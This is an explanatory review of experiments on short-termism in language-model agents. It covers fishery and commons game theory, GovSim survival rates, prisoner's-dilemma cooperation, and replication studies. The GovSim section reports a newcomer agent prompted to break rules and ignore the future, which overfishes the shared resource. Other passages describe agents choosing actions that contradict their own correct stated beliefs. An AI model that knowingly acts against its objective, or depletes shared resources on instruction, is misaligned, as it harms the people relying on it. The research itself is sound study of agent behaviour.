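# Short-termism in language-model agents: what the experiments show

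## What short-termism means, and why a depleted resource does not prove it

Short-termism is behaviour that gives up larger later outcomes for smaller early ones. Examples include a fishing fleet that strips a bay in one season and a firm that skips maintenance to improve this quarter's figures. Researchers now test for it in language-model agents. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It becomes an agent when it repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, and each action affects the situation it observes next. One example is a model that orders stock for a simulated shop every week and starts each week with whatever its earlier orders left on the shelves.

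Whether an agent is short-termist depends on its stated objective, which for a language model is usually in the prompt. An agent told to earn as much as possible over a year is short-termist if it uses up its budget in a week, but one told to earn as much as possible today can ignore tomorrow without being short-termist. The term describes the agent's behavior and does not imply a particular cause.

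Much of the evidence comes from experiments with common-pool resources, such as fisheries, pastures and aquifers. These are limited resources shared by many users, where whatever one user takes is lost to the others. Researchers let several agents draw on such a resource round after round and measure how long it lasts. Agents sometimes empty it early, and go without for the rest of the run, because they care too little about the future. But agents that look far ahead and value next year's catch exactly as much as today's can also empty a lake in the first month.

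### One lake, five users

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation of shared resources that includes a lake holding at most 100 units of fish. Each month the users take what they want, and whatever remains doubles, up to the limit of 100. If they take 50 from a full lake, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they take 60, the remaining 40 grow only to 80. The sustainability threshold is the most that users can take in one month without leaving less fish for the next, so for a full lake it is 50. Five users who share this equally can each take 10 units every month indefinitely.

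Whether fishers should deplete a stock depends on their time horizon, meaning how far ahead they count the effects of an action. The standard measure is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an outcome's value for each period of delay. At a discount factor of 0.9 per month, 10 fish next month count as 9 today, and 10 fish the month after count as 8.1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) states the convention that a small discount factor corresponds to a short planning horizon. If the discount factor is δ, a catch of x every month forever, starting now, is worth x/(1 − δ) today.

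A lone owner can take 50 fish a month forever, or 100 now and nothing afterwards. If the owner values a fish next month at δ times a fish today, the steady catch is worth 50/(1 − δ), which exceeds 100 whenever δ is above 0.5. The threshold is the same for a single fish, which becomes two by next month if left in the lake. Those two are worth 2δ today, which is more than 1 when δ is above 0.5. The owner therefore needs little patience to prefer the steady catch, and would take all 100 now only if they valued next month's fish at less than half as much as this month's.

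If the same person shares the lake with four others who take 10 each, 60 remain. The fifth user can take all 60 now and nothing afterwards, or 10 a month for ever. The steady catch is worth 10/(1 − δ), which reaches 60 only when δ is 5/6, or about 0.83. A user with a discount factor of 0.7 would therefore preserve the lake as its sole owner but empty it as one of five users, even if the other four showed restraint.

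In this lake, restraint is in the interest of each of n equal users when the discount factor is at least n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two users and 10/11 for ten. The threshold rises with the number of users because a user who empties the lake keeps all of the extra catch but bears only its own share of the future loss. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, found the same pattern in a more realistic fishery, where users could also punish a defector by fishing the stock down. When fishing costs were low and the stock grew by at most 20% per period, cooperation could hold among 2 users at a discount factor of 0.9, among 3 at 0.95 and among 15 at 0.99. At the same discount factors, the fast-growing lake above would support cooperation among 9, 19 and 99 users. The discount factor that separates patient from impatient use of a commons therefore depends on the growth rate, the costs and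 the number of users.

### Four causes of the same catch

Suppose one of the five users asks for 60 in the first month. Its instructions are to catch as many fish as it can over a long run, and its partners are in fact content with 10 each. The request is a bad choice for that goal, and at least four faults could explain it.

A user may lack foresight, the ability to predict correctly how an action will affect later states. A user that assumes the lake returns to 100 whatever remains sees no harm in taking 60. It could value next year as highly as today, and care about the other users, and still empty the lake because it expects the lake to refill.

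The agent may be wrong about what the others will do, and a small error is enough to make it empty the lake. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 may understand the lake perfectly. If it expects the others to take 10 fish each, it compares a steady catch worth 100 with an immediate 60, and restrains itself. If it expects them to take 12 each, or 48 in total, it can take only 2 a month if the lake is to recover. Two a month forever is worth 20 to it, less than the 52 it could take now, so it empties the lake.

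If an agent expects the others to take everything they can, its best choice doesn't depend on its discount factor. The others will take whatever it leaves, so restraint saves nothing for next month, and asking for as much as possible is best however patient the agent is. According to Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, the core of the classic argument about the commons is that when the others exploit the resource with maximum effort, it can be best to do the same until the resource is gone. This expectation can also be self-fulfilling. If five agents all hold it, they will empty the lake in the first month, and each will have predicted the others correctly. This matters for self-play, in which all the agents are copies of the same model, because a pessimistic belief is an error only if the partners would have held back.

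A third possibility is value weighting, which is how much the agent cares about later outcomes or outcomes for others. A user with a discount factor of 0.7 values 10 a month for ever at about 33, so it prefers 60 now. Most people mean this when they call an agent short-sighted, even though this user understands the lake and trusts its partners. Concern for others can also lead an agent to preserve the lake. If the user counted the catch of all five equally, it would face the lone owner's problem, where a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to make preserving the lake worthwhile, so at 0.7 it would not empty it. An emptied lake can therefore result from selfishness as easily as from impatience.

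Finally, an agent may state or represent the right assessment but not act on it. For example, the agent writes that anything above 10 will shrink the lake, that its partners are keeping to 10 and that it wants the lake to last, but then it asks for 60. There are precedents in simpler tasks. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in a task where a model, Gemma2 27B, had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The model first worked out the quantities that a standard decision rule needs, and 89% of its written rationales were correct. The paper concludes that models in this position know what to do but fail to act on it.

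Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for the same thing by separating decisions into beliefs about the current state, preferences over outcomes, and the step that turns both into action. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small text maze with a key and a locked door. In separate queries, they asked it about the same situations, for example whether there was a wall in a given direction. In three cases the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to walk that way. They also tracked the model's preferred move while it reasoned. That preference changed 682 times, and the correctness of the model's reported beliefs changed in only 14 of those cases. The three wall cases are illustrations and don't show how common such failures are. None of this is short-termism, because a wall is a fact about the present.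 But it does show that knowing an agent's stated beliefs are correct is not enough to predict what it will do.

### A known last month, and an unknown one

So far the lake example has had no end date. Now suppose everyone knows the run stops after month 12. Suppose also that the users are selfish but perfectly patient, meaning they value a fish in month 12 as much as a fish in month 1.

In month 12, the users have no reason to leave any fish, so all five ask for as much as they can get. If they split the lake equally, each gets 20. In month 11, a user that takes 10 can expect another 20 in month 12, for a total of 30. A user that takes 60 while the others take 10 ends up with 60. All five can work this out, so they empty the lake in month 11. Month 10 is then the last month with fish to share, and each user again chooses between 30 and 60. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward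 induction, applies to every earlier month, so the five users empty the lake in month 1 and get 20 fish each. If all five users had taken 10 a month for eleven months and emptied the lake in the twelfth, each would have had 130.

The lake is empty after a month even though each user foresees exactly what will happen, has correct beliefs about the others and does not discount the future at all.

A known end date does not by itself make users empty the lake early. A lone owner with the same calendar takes 50 a month for eleven months and 100 in the last, 650 in total. A user whose four partners take 10 a month whatever happens does best by taking 10 a month for eleven months and 60 in the twelfth. Both should empty the lake in the final month and no earlier. The collapse comes sooner only if users expect others to reason selfishly. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which runs the GovSim fishery for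 120 rounds with a known end, likewise treats exhausting the fish in the final rounds as optimal. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a 20-round commons in which group welfare is highest when everyone holds back for 19 rounds and then takes all they can. A survival measure that marks such a group down for its last round penalises the best strategy.

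Actual models do not consistently reason back to the first month. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play several games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Backward induction predicts defection from the first round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, stayed above 54% through round 9 and fell to 0% in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, compared with the 10 to 20% typical of people. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate never exceeded 2.7%.

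These results are not enough to rank the three models by far-sightedness. GPT-5 Nano plays the textbook strategy for a selfish player that expects selfish opponents, but a model that considered only the current round would play the same way. Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the last round makes sense if only points matter. Claude Opus 4.6 gives up points by cooperating in the last round, and patience cannot explain this because there are no later rounds to benefit from. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a value in its own right for this model, but concedes that the model may not be inclined to apply backward induction here.

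Smaller and older models seem to respond to whether a game has a fixed end without working out how close that end is. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a game in which four players choose how many of 20 tokens to put in a shared pot. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had only a stated probability of continuing than when it had a fixed length. Yet when the prompt announced the last round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the settings. Teo thinks the model retrieves a response suited to the type of game and does no step-by-step calculation.

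An uncertain ending is simpler, because it has the same effect as discounting. Suppose the run continues after each month with probability p, and the user is perfectly patient. Next month's 10 fish are worth 10p today, because there may be no next month, and the following month's 10 are worth 10p². These are the earlier calculations with p in place of δ. With five selfish users, each restrains itself only if p is at least 5/6, which means an expected run of at least six months. If the user also discounts, p is multiplied by the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.95 or an 85% chance of continuing would each support restraint alone, but their product is about 0.81, which is too low, so the users deplete the lake. An outside observer cannot tell an impatient user from one that expects the run to stop soon.

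Experimenters therefore often state the probability that a game will continue. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) guarantees 200 rounds, then uses a known 75% chance of continuing after each round. It notes that matched games of fixed length are the cleanest way to isolate the effect of possible future rounds. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave models identical records of past play but different instructions, which described either a final round or possible further interaction. The models' choices changed with the instructions. Since the history was the same, the difference must come from how the models interpreted what they were told about the future.

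Considering how soon a game might end can also make an agent less cooperative. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a Gemini model reasoned explicitly about this and quickly switched to defection when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. An OpenAI model gave the game's likely length little weight and kept cooperating, which greatly lowered its score.

Results are hard to interpret when an experiment hides the end date and gives no probability that the game will continue, because the agent must guess the length and nobody knows what it guessed. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) scored models against the backward-induction benchmark, which treats sustained cooperation as a departure from rational play. But the players did not know that the game would last 15 rounds, and conditional cooperation can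 be an equilibrium strategy when the horizon is unknown. The revised version withdrew the benchmark and reported the cooperation rate, about 90%, without judging whether it was rational. Leaving the number of rounds out of the prompt can also make play erratic. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents without this information acted as if they were switching at random between short-term and long-term play, to a degree that depended heavily on the model.

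### What economists expect of patient users

Garrett Hardin argued in his 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons that free access to a shared pasture ruins it. This prediction fits open access, where newcomers keep arriving as long as there is a profit to make, but it is too strong as a general claim. Almost all experiments with language-model agents instead have a fixed group of users, an arrangement economists call common property. The theory's predictions for common property are far less gloomy and far less definite.

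The standard model comes from Levhari and Mirman's *The Great Fish War* (1980). Two parties fish the same stock. Each takes account of the other's catch, but responds only to the current amount of fish, not to what either party did in the past. According to Akao and Sorger's summary, the stock settles at a positive level, but a lower one than the two would choose if they cooperated. This happens even though both parties know how the stock grows and each has planned correctly for its own benefit.

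Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, then worked out all the equilibria of such games in which users respond only to the current stock. They found that the users always end up with less than they could have had, but not always because of overuse. In one example, the users take too little. Akao and Sorger report a 1998 result of Sorger's that gives conditions under which the same game has both a sustainable equilibrium and one in which everybody harvests as fast as possible until nothing remains. They also cite a model in which exhausting the resource is the best plan for the group as a whole.

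The strongest result is Akao and Sorger's theorem that, for practically any well-behaved path a resource might follow, there is a game with fairly standard assumptions in which selfish users produce that path in equilibrium. The path of a resource therefore supports very few conclusions about its users without independent knowledge of the payoffs, the discounting and the users' expectations. The theorem does not mean that anything can happen in a given lake, because it lets the theorist choose the payoffs to suit the path and requires a sufficiently low discount factor.

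Selfish users with excellent foresight normally fall short of what a cooperating group would achieve, so falling short of that benchmark does not show short-termism. A better comparison is with a selfish user who has a stated discount factor. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for a shared energy reserve in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Their selfish benchmark preserves the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95 and drains it under scarcity at 0.90. They still warn that limited planning, partial understanding of how the reserve renews or failed coordination could each explain why their agents drained it.

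### Telling the causes apart

Watching what an agent does is not enough to show how far ahead it plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model behaviour as the product of a reward function, which captures what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They prove that behaviour alone never determines both. Any behaviour fits any reward function, given a strange enough planner. Any behaviour also fits a planner that considers only the immediate reward, if the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. An agent that takes 10 fish a month for a century may therefore be planning no further than the end of the month and simply like taking 10. Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule this out, because explanations of this kind are among the simplest.

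Researchers can infer more about an agent's rewards if they assume something about how it plans. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes an agent that chooses well but with a certain kind of randomness. The agent's behaviour in any single setting leaves its rewards ambiguous, but researchers can recover them, up to a constant, by observing it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. For the lake, this is a reason to change the situation and see what the agent does, and to ask it questions along the way.

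The table shows how a user that over-fishes when sharing the resource should respond to three such changes if only one of the four causes is at work.

| Cause | Alone on the lake | Told that each partner will take exactly 10 | Asked separately what the lake will hold next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor foresight | Takes more than 50 | Takes more than 10 | Wrong answer |
| Wrong beliefs about others | Takes 50 | Takes 10 | Right answer, once it knows the others' catch |
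| Low weight on later outcomes | Takes 50 if δ is above 0.5, otherwise everything | Takes 60 if δ is below 5/6 | Right answer |
| Gap between diagnosis and action | May take more than 50 | May take more than 10 | Right answer |

The lone-agent test is the most natural one to run, but it can mislead. A user with a discount factor of 0.7 passes it. A researcher who saw that user keep its own lake and empty a shared one would probably wrongly blame its beliefs about the others. The experimenter can catch this error with scripted partners, whose behaviour is fixed and announced, because the user still takes 60 when it knows that the others will take 10. Teo used a version of this method, telling models what the other players contributed on average and recording the response. This measures how a model reacts to its partners separately from its guesses about them. The 32-billion-parameter model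 gave roughly half a token more for each extra token from the others, close to the human range, while the 1.5-billion model hardly responded.

A correct forecast given separately shows that the model can work out next month's stock when asked, but not that it had done so when it chose its catch. An agent that forecasts well on request and still over-fishes may have made the forecast and disregarded it, or may never have made it while choosing. Having the agent write down its forecast just before it acts helps distinguish these explanations, but also prompts it to think about the future.

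Low weight on later outcomes and a gap between diagnosis and action produce similar results in the table. Changing the payoffs can distinguish them. A user with a discount factor of 0.7 should start restraining itself when the group shrinks from five to two, because the minimum discount factor for restraint falls to 2/3. A user that merely fails to act on its own conclusions has no reason to change its behavior then.

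Experimenters can also change the instructions in two ways. They can state an end date or a chance of continuing, so that the agent doesn't have to guess how long the run is likely to last. They can also state an objective, which determines what counts as a mistake. Discounting later months is a mistake if the agent was told to maximise its total catch over twelve months, but not if it was told only that it is a fisherman, because that instruction doesn't specify how much later months should count. Willis and colleagues varied the objective by asking each model for strategies with either a selfish or a collective attitude, which makes it possible to see how much of the overuse comes from the instruction.

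### The kinds of study

Few experiments include all of these manipulations, and each kind of study detects some causes better than others. Simulations of shared resources, beginning with GovSim, come closest to the lake. They involve foresight, beliefs and value weighting all at once, which makes them realistic but hard to interpret. Strategic games leave out most of the resource dynamics and are better at showing what a model expects of other players. Business simulations put weeks between a decision and the resulting loss, so foresight and follow-through matter more. Planning tasks, together with measurements of a model's internal activity, can test whether a model has the right prediction available when it makes the wrong move. Questionnaires that offer a choice between smaller sooner rewards and larger later ones come closest to measuring a discount factor directly. Some also test for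 hyperbolic discounting, in which the first stretch of delay reduces a reward's value more than later stretches of the same length. However, the model never faces the outcome it picks. Experiments with human players provide a comparison, and records of deployed agents help show whether the failures also occur outside simulations.

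## The GovSim experiments: groups of models sharing a fishery, a pasture and a river

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues used GovSim, the simulation behind the lake example, to test whether groups of language-model agents could keep a shared resource going for a year. Most could not. The models date from 2023 and the first half of 2024 and are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The experiment still matters because other researchers keep reusing its design, and because Piatti and colleagues proposed an explanation for the failures, which was that the agents could not work out the long-term effects of their own greed.

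### How a run works

Each run has five agents, all copies of one model, called John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. In the fishery, they share the lake described above, with catches counted in tons. In the pasture, they are shepherds who decide how many flocks to send to 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the river scenario, they own factories that make widgets, and each pallet pollutes 1% of the water. The grass and the clean water regrow exactly as the fish do, so the arithmetic is the same in all three scenarios.

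Each month begins with a harvest, in which each agent requests an amount without knowing what the others are requesting. If the requests add up to more than the stock, the program hands out units at random until none are left. In the fishery, a simulated mayor then announces who caught how much, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. Each agent writes down what it needs to remember from the conversation, and these notes appear in its later prompts. Then the remaining stock doubles. If the stock falls below 5 units, the resource collapses and nobody can take any more.

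The agents cannot talk until after the first harvest, in January. If they ask for all the fish that month, the fishery collapses before they can discuss it.

The paper's appendix prints the agents' prompts. Each fisherman earns $1,000 per ton, and his goal is to optimise his income "in the long run over many months". The shepherds have a similar long-term goal. The fishery prompt contains the growth rule and a worked example, in which five fishermen catch 30 tons out of 90 and the lake returns to 100. The question about the harvest ends with an instruction to think step by step. None of these prompts gives an end date, although every run stops after 12 months.

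A group that empties the lake in its first month is short-termist by this objective, because "many months" gives an agent no reason to expect an early end. However, the goal concerns each fisherman's own income, and in the first month he doesn't know what the other four will do. If he guesses that they will overfish, he might still take all he can.

Piatti and colleagues' main measure is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts all 12 months. They also report how many months it lasted, how equally the agents shared it, and efficiency, which is the total harvest as a percentage of the 600 units that five agents could take in a year at 10 each per month. A group that empties the lake in month 1 gets 100 of those 600 units, or 16.7%. Over-usage, the share of harvests above the sustainable amount, is harder to interpret because a group can score lower despite depleting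 the resource sooner. Llama-3-8B emptied every resource in the first month and scored 20%, while Qwen-110B's resources lasted 4.5 months on average and it scored 47%.

### Most groups failed in the first month or two

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, or 15 runs per model. They count 15 models, though their tables list 16. Only five models ever kept a resource going for the full year.

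| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| The other 11 models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top three are closer than they look from the percentages, since they succeeded in eight, seven and six of 15 runs. The gap between them and the rest is much clearer. Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, among others, lost the resource in the first month of every run.

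The differences between scenarios are more informative than the ranking. GPT-4-turbo preserved the lake in all five runs but lost the pasture after two months each time. Claude 3 Opus preserved the pasture in four of five runs but lost the river in the first month of every run. The payoffs, delays and number of users were the same in all three scenarios, so a model with a fixed discount factor and fixed expectations about its partners should have treated the three resources alike. Low weight on later outcomes cannot explain these results by itself, unless that weight changes with the story.

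Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one variable, fish, while the other scenarios involve two, such as sheep and grass. This fits the results for most of the models, but not for Claude 3 Opus, which did better with the pasture than with the fishery. The fishery may also be easier because it is more familiar. Training data probably contains far more about overfishing than about widget factories that share a river, and models could have learned restraint from it.

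Agents can also plan badly and still survive. GPT-4o agents never lost the lake, but they caught an average of only 71 tons each over the year, out of a sustainable 120, which is a large loss for agents whose goal is income. One conversation between GPT-4 agents suggests how this can happen. The five had caught 49 tons from a full lake, and John warned that they were cutting it close. Kate then proposed a joint limit of 40 tons, so that more fish could reproduce and incomes would be more stable. But the 51 tons left in the lake were already enough to fill it again, so leaving 60 would not have produced any more fish the next month. Like an agent that expects an empty lake to refill, Kate was wrong about what happens next month, but her mistake was overly cautious and so doesn't lower the survival rate.

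### A greedy newcomer, and groups that could not talk

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a group that had learned restraint could maintain it when a newcomer joined. Four GPT-4o agents shared the resource for three months, and then a fifth joined them without seeing the history. The researchers told it to make money and break rules if necessary, and that it did not care whether any fish were left in the future. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average harvest per agent fell from 66 units to 35.

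The number of successful runs fell from eight to five. All five fishery runs still survived, but every pasture and river run collapsed. The experiment also changed more than one thing, because the four original agents now had a line in their prompts about caring for their village.

A newcomer that empties the lake is not strictly short-termist, since its instructions give the future no weight. More surprisingly, the newcomer sometimes held back. In one GPT-4 conversation, the newcomer, Luke, had just caught 40 tons out of a total of 80. When the others objected, he conceded that he had been thinking of immediate returns and offered to discuss a more balanced plan. Evidently, an instruction to ignore the future does not fully determine how a model weighs it, at least when four other agents are asking it to reconsider.

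To measure how much such conversations help, the researchers removed them for the four models with survival rates above 10%. Over-usage, or how often the agents took too much, rose by about 22 percentage points, but the resource lasted only about one month less on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. In many runs, particularly in the fishery, the stock recovered after the agents overused it.

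When the agents could talk, about 54% of their messages were negotiation, 45% were exchanges of information, and about 1% involved making excuses or punishing someone. GPT-4-turbo classified the messages, and a human annotator agreed with its more detailed labels 72% of the time. According to Piatti and colleagues, agents that had caught more than the others usually avoided the subject and did not argue for a larger share.

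### What the four sub-skill tests measured

To find out why some models did better, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four tests outside the simulation, each with 150 problems. Every problem contained the rules of the scenario and a randomly chosen stock. They compared a model's score on each test with the number of months its groups survived. The R² values below give the share of the variation in survival time explained by a straight-line fit to the test scores.

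| Test | What the model had to answer | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | How much will there be next month if each agent takes a given amount? | 0.69 |
| Sustainable action | How much would you take this month? | 0.92 |
| Threshold, with assumption | If all take the same, what is the most each can take without shrinking the stock? | 0.76 |
| Threshold, without assumption | The same question, without the statement that all take the same | 0.82 |

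All four fits are strong. In the abstract, the researchers conclude that most models fail because they cannot "formulate and analyze hypotheses" about long-term effects, but in the body of the paper they write only that this may be the reason.

There is a good case for their view. The weakest models usually could not predict the next month's fish stock. Llama-2-7B got it right in 19% of the fishery problems and Mistral-7B in 26%, while GPT-4 got it right in all of them. An agent that cannot tell how many fish a catch will leave has no way to compare that catch with next month's income, however much weight it gives the future. Models that did better on such problems also tended to keep the fish stock from collapsing for longer. The prompts already asked for long-run income, so the researchers did not have to assume that the agents were pursuing some other goal.

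The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The models differ in size, training and general ability, and one that is better at arithmetic is usually also better at following instructions, reading a scenario and negotiating. The researchers did not control for general ability, so a test of general knowledge might have predicted survival about as well. The slope of each fitted line also depends mostly on five of the 16 models, because the other 11 lasted less than two months on average.

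The test with the best fit is the least useful as an explanation because, in the fishery, its question is practically the one the agents face at harvest time. A high R² therefore means, unsurprisingly, that models which choose modest catches in the test also do so in the simulation, but it doesn't show why. The most direct test of foresight, predicting next month's stock, has the lowest R² of the four.

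On the sustainable-action test, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time when averaged over the three scenarios, though the best score in the fishery alone was 66%. Piatti and colleagues describe the choice as made "in isolation" because the model had no history or conversation to go on, but the prompt still mentions the four other fishermen. A selfish model that expected the others to be greedy could therefore fail this test even with perfect foresight.

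In the last test, a model must work out the most that each fisherman can catch without shrinking the stock, but it isn't told that they all catch the same amount. It passes if it assumes equal shares. The researchers interpret the test as a measure of beliefs about other agents, and report a strong link between this ability and survival. But the test doesn't require predicting what anyone else will do, and a model could pass while still expecting its partners to overfish the lake.

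Llama-3-70B's results are the hardest to reconcile with the paper's explanation. The model found the sustainable catch in 97 to 100% of problems when the question stated that all agents take the same amount, but it chose a sustainable amount at most 4% of the time, and its groups lost every resource in the first month. Only 16% of its forecasts of next month's fish were correct, which supports the explanation. In the pasture, however, it forecast the grass correctly in 76% of problems and never chose a sustainable number of flocks. GPT-4 got every pasture forecast right, but its pastures still lasted only about two months.

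These models could make the right prediction when asked, but it is unclear whether they did so when choosing how much to take, even though the prompt had them reason step by step. They may also have expected their partners to take too much, and in these runs they would have been right. GovSim cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers did not give the agents partners with fixed, announced catches or ask for a forecast just before each harvest.

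### The universalization hint

Piatti and colleagues tested their explanation by adding one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the shared resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a given amount. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?", which earlier psychological research had found people use when judging behaviour in social dilemmas. They wanted an agent about to take as many fish as possible to see what would happen if all five did the same.

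On average, the hint extended survival by about four months and raised each agent's harvest by 29 units and efficiency by 24 points. These averages exclude two cases that had already reached the maximum. The experiment also left out Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive at about $20 for a full 12-month run.

The hint did not change the payoffs or the objective, and it included no instruction to care more about the future. A model that knowingly preferred 60 fish now to 10 a month would have had no reason to respond to it, so the hint's success counts against impatience as the main cause of overuse. Piatti and colleagues take it as support for their own explanation, that the agents had not seen the consequences of overuse until they read the hint.

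But the hint also includes the sustainable amount, which the researchers had calculated for the current stock (10 units each when the resource is full). At least three explanations could account for the hint's effect. An agent that could not do the arithmetic no longer has to. An agent unsure about its partners may assume they have read the same sentence and will stick to the same number. Or an agent may treat any number next to a warning as a rule and follow it, as models generally follow instructions.

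Two models that lost every resource in the first month show how much the hint's effect varied.

| Model and scenario | Finds the threshold when asked | Chooses a sustainable amount | Months survived | Months with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, fishery | 9% | 0% | 1 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, pasture | 0% | 0% | 1 | 10.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, river | 26% | 0% | 1 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, fishery | 100% | 4% | 1 | 12 |
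| Llama-3-70B, pasture | 97% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B, river | 97% | 3% | 1 | 12 |

Claude 3 Haiku could rarely calculate the threshold, so the hint may have helped it in the fishery and the pasture simply by supplying the number. Llama-3-70B could already calculate the threshold, so the hint must have helped it in some other way, such as by bringing the number to its attention at the right moment or making the number look like a shared limit. It is unclear why the hint had no effect on Llama-3-70B in the pasture.

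GPT-4o gives the most telling result, because it already kept the fishery going without the hint. With the hint, its average catch rose from 71 tons to 117, just under the sustainable maximum of 120. If the hint worked by making agents imagine the damage from everyone's greed, an already overcautious model should have stayed cautious. GPT-4o seems to have used the hint as a target, which was sensible and greatly improved the agents' incomes, but didn't require any thought about what would happen if everybody overfished.

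### Three replications

Three groups of researchers have since rerun parts of the experiment. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with eight of the original models, three runs each. It confirmed two claims, that only the largest models sustain the resource and that the hint helps. Without the hint, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived all 12 months, and the other six models lasted no more than two. With the hint, both Llama-3 models and GPT-3.5 also reached 12 months, but the two small Llama-2 models still exhausted the fishery in the first month. GPT-4o's catch again rose, from 71 tons to 116.

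van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also reproduced the original pattern with model size. But when they added Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from a larger one, meaning trained on its outputs, they found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size. The improvement came at a higher computing cost.

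Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found a clear exception to the claim about size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a distilled reasoning model with only 14 billion parameters, sustained the resource. Size therefore predicted success fairly well among the 2024 models, but a model doesn't have to be large to succeed. This fits the original authors' view that the failures came from weak reasoning. However, training a model to reason can also improve its arithmetic, its reading of the rules and its guesses about other agents, so the result doesn't show that better foresight made the difference.

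#### New models and another language

Among the newer models that Curvo and colleagues tested in the fishery, DeepSeek-V3 did best. Its agents caught 119 of a possible 120 tons each without any hint, and it has 671 billion parameters, which fits the original claim about size. With two small Qwen2.5 models, the fishery collapsed after about a month. When the larger of the two was given the hint, the fishery lasted nearly eight months on average, but only one of the three runs reached the end.

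Without the hint, every GPT-4o-mini agent ended up with exactly 20 tons, and the lake was empty after one month. Twenty tons is an equal share of the 100 in the lake, but when every agent took that much, no fish were left to reproduce. This looks more like dividing the current stock correctly and ignoring the next month than like greed, which gives some support to Piatti and colleagues' explanation. With the hint, every agent caught exactly 120 tons over the year, or 10 a month.

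Curvo and colleagues also translated the fishery instructions into Japanese. They thought training data from a culture that values group harmony might make the agents more cooperative. The translation made little difference to survival. DeepSeek-V3 again lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11 and GPT-4o-mini lasted one. DeepSeek-V3's average catch did fall, from 119 tons to 86, so the Japanese instructions may have made it more cautious or less exact. None of the models had specifically Japanese training, which limits what this test can show about culture.

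#### A resource nobody wants

In another variation, five housemates had to spend time and effort taking out trash, which made the house unlivable if it reached 100 units. Curvo and colleagues designed this as a mirror image of the fishery, with equivalent mathematics, yet most of the models that had failed in the fishery succeeded here. Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini all survived 12 months in every run, although the amounts they removed were more erratic than their catches in the fishery.

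Curvo and colleagues connect this to loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. A simpler explanation is that an agent that tends to name large numbers will overfish a lake but keep a house clean. In the original tests, Llama-2-13B found the sustainable catch in about 1% of fishery problems, so it is unlikely to have kept the house livable through careful planning. The agents also talked about taking turns, which they never did in the fishery, and this suggests that they drew on familiar ideas about sharing chores.

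So survival is poor evidence of foresight, because a model can pass when what it would do anyway happens to suit the scenario.

#### Mixed groups

All the groups described so far consisted of copies of one model. Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed GPT-4o-mini, which had failed to sustain the lake, with models that had succeeded.

| Group | Share of runs that survived | Average months |
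|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | all | 12 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | one in three | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | none | 1 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | none | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | none | 3.7 |

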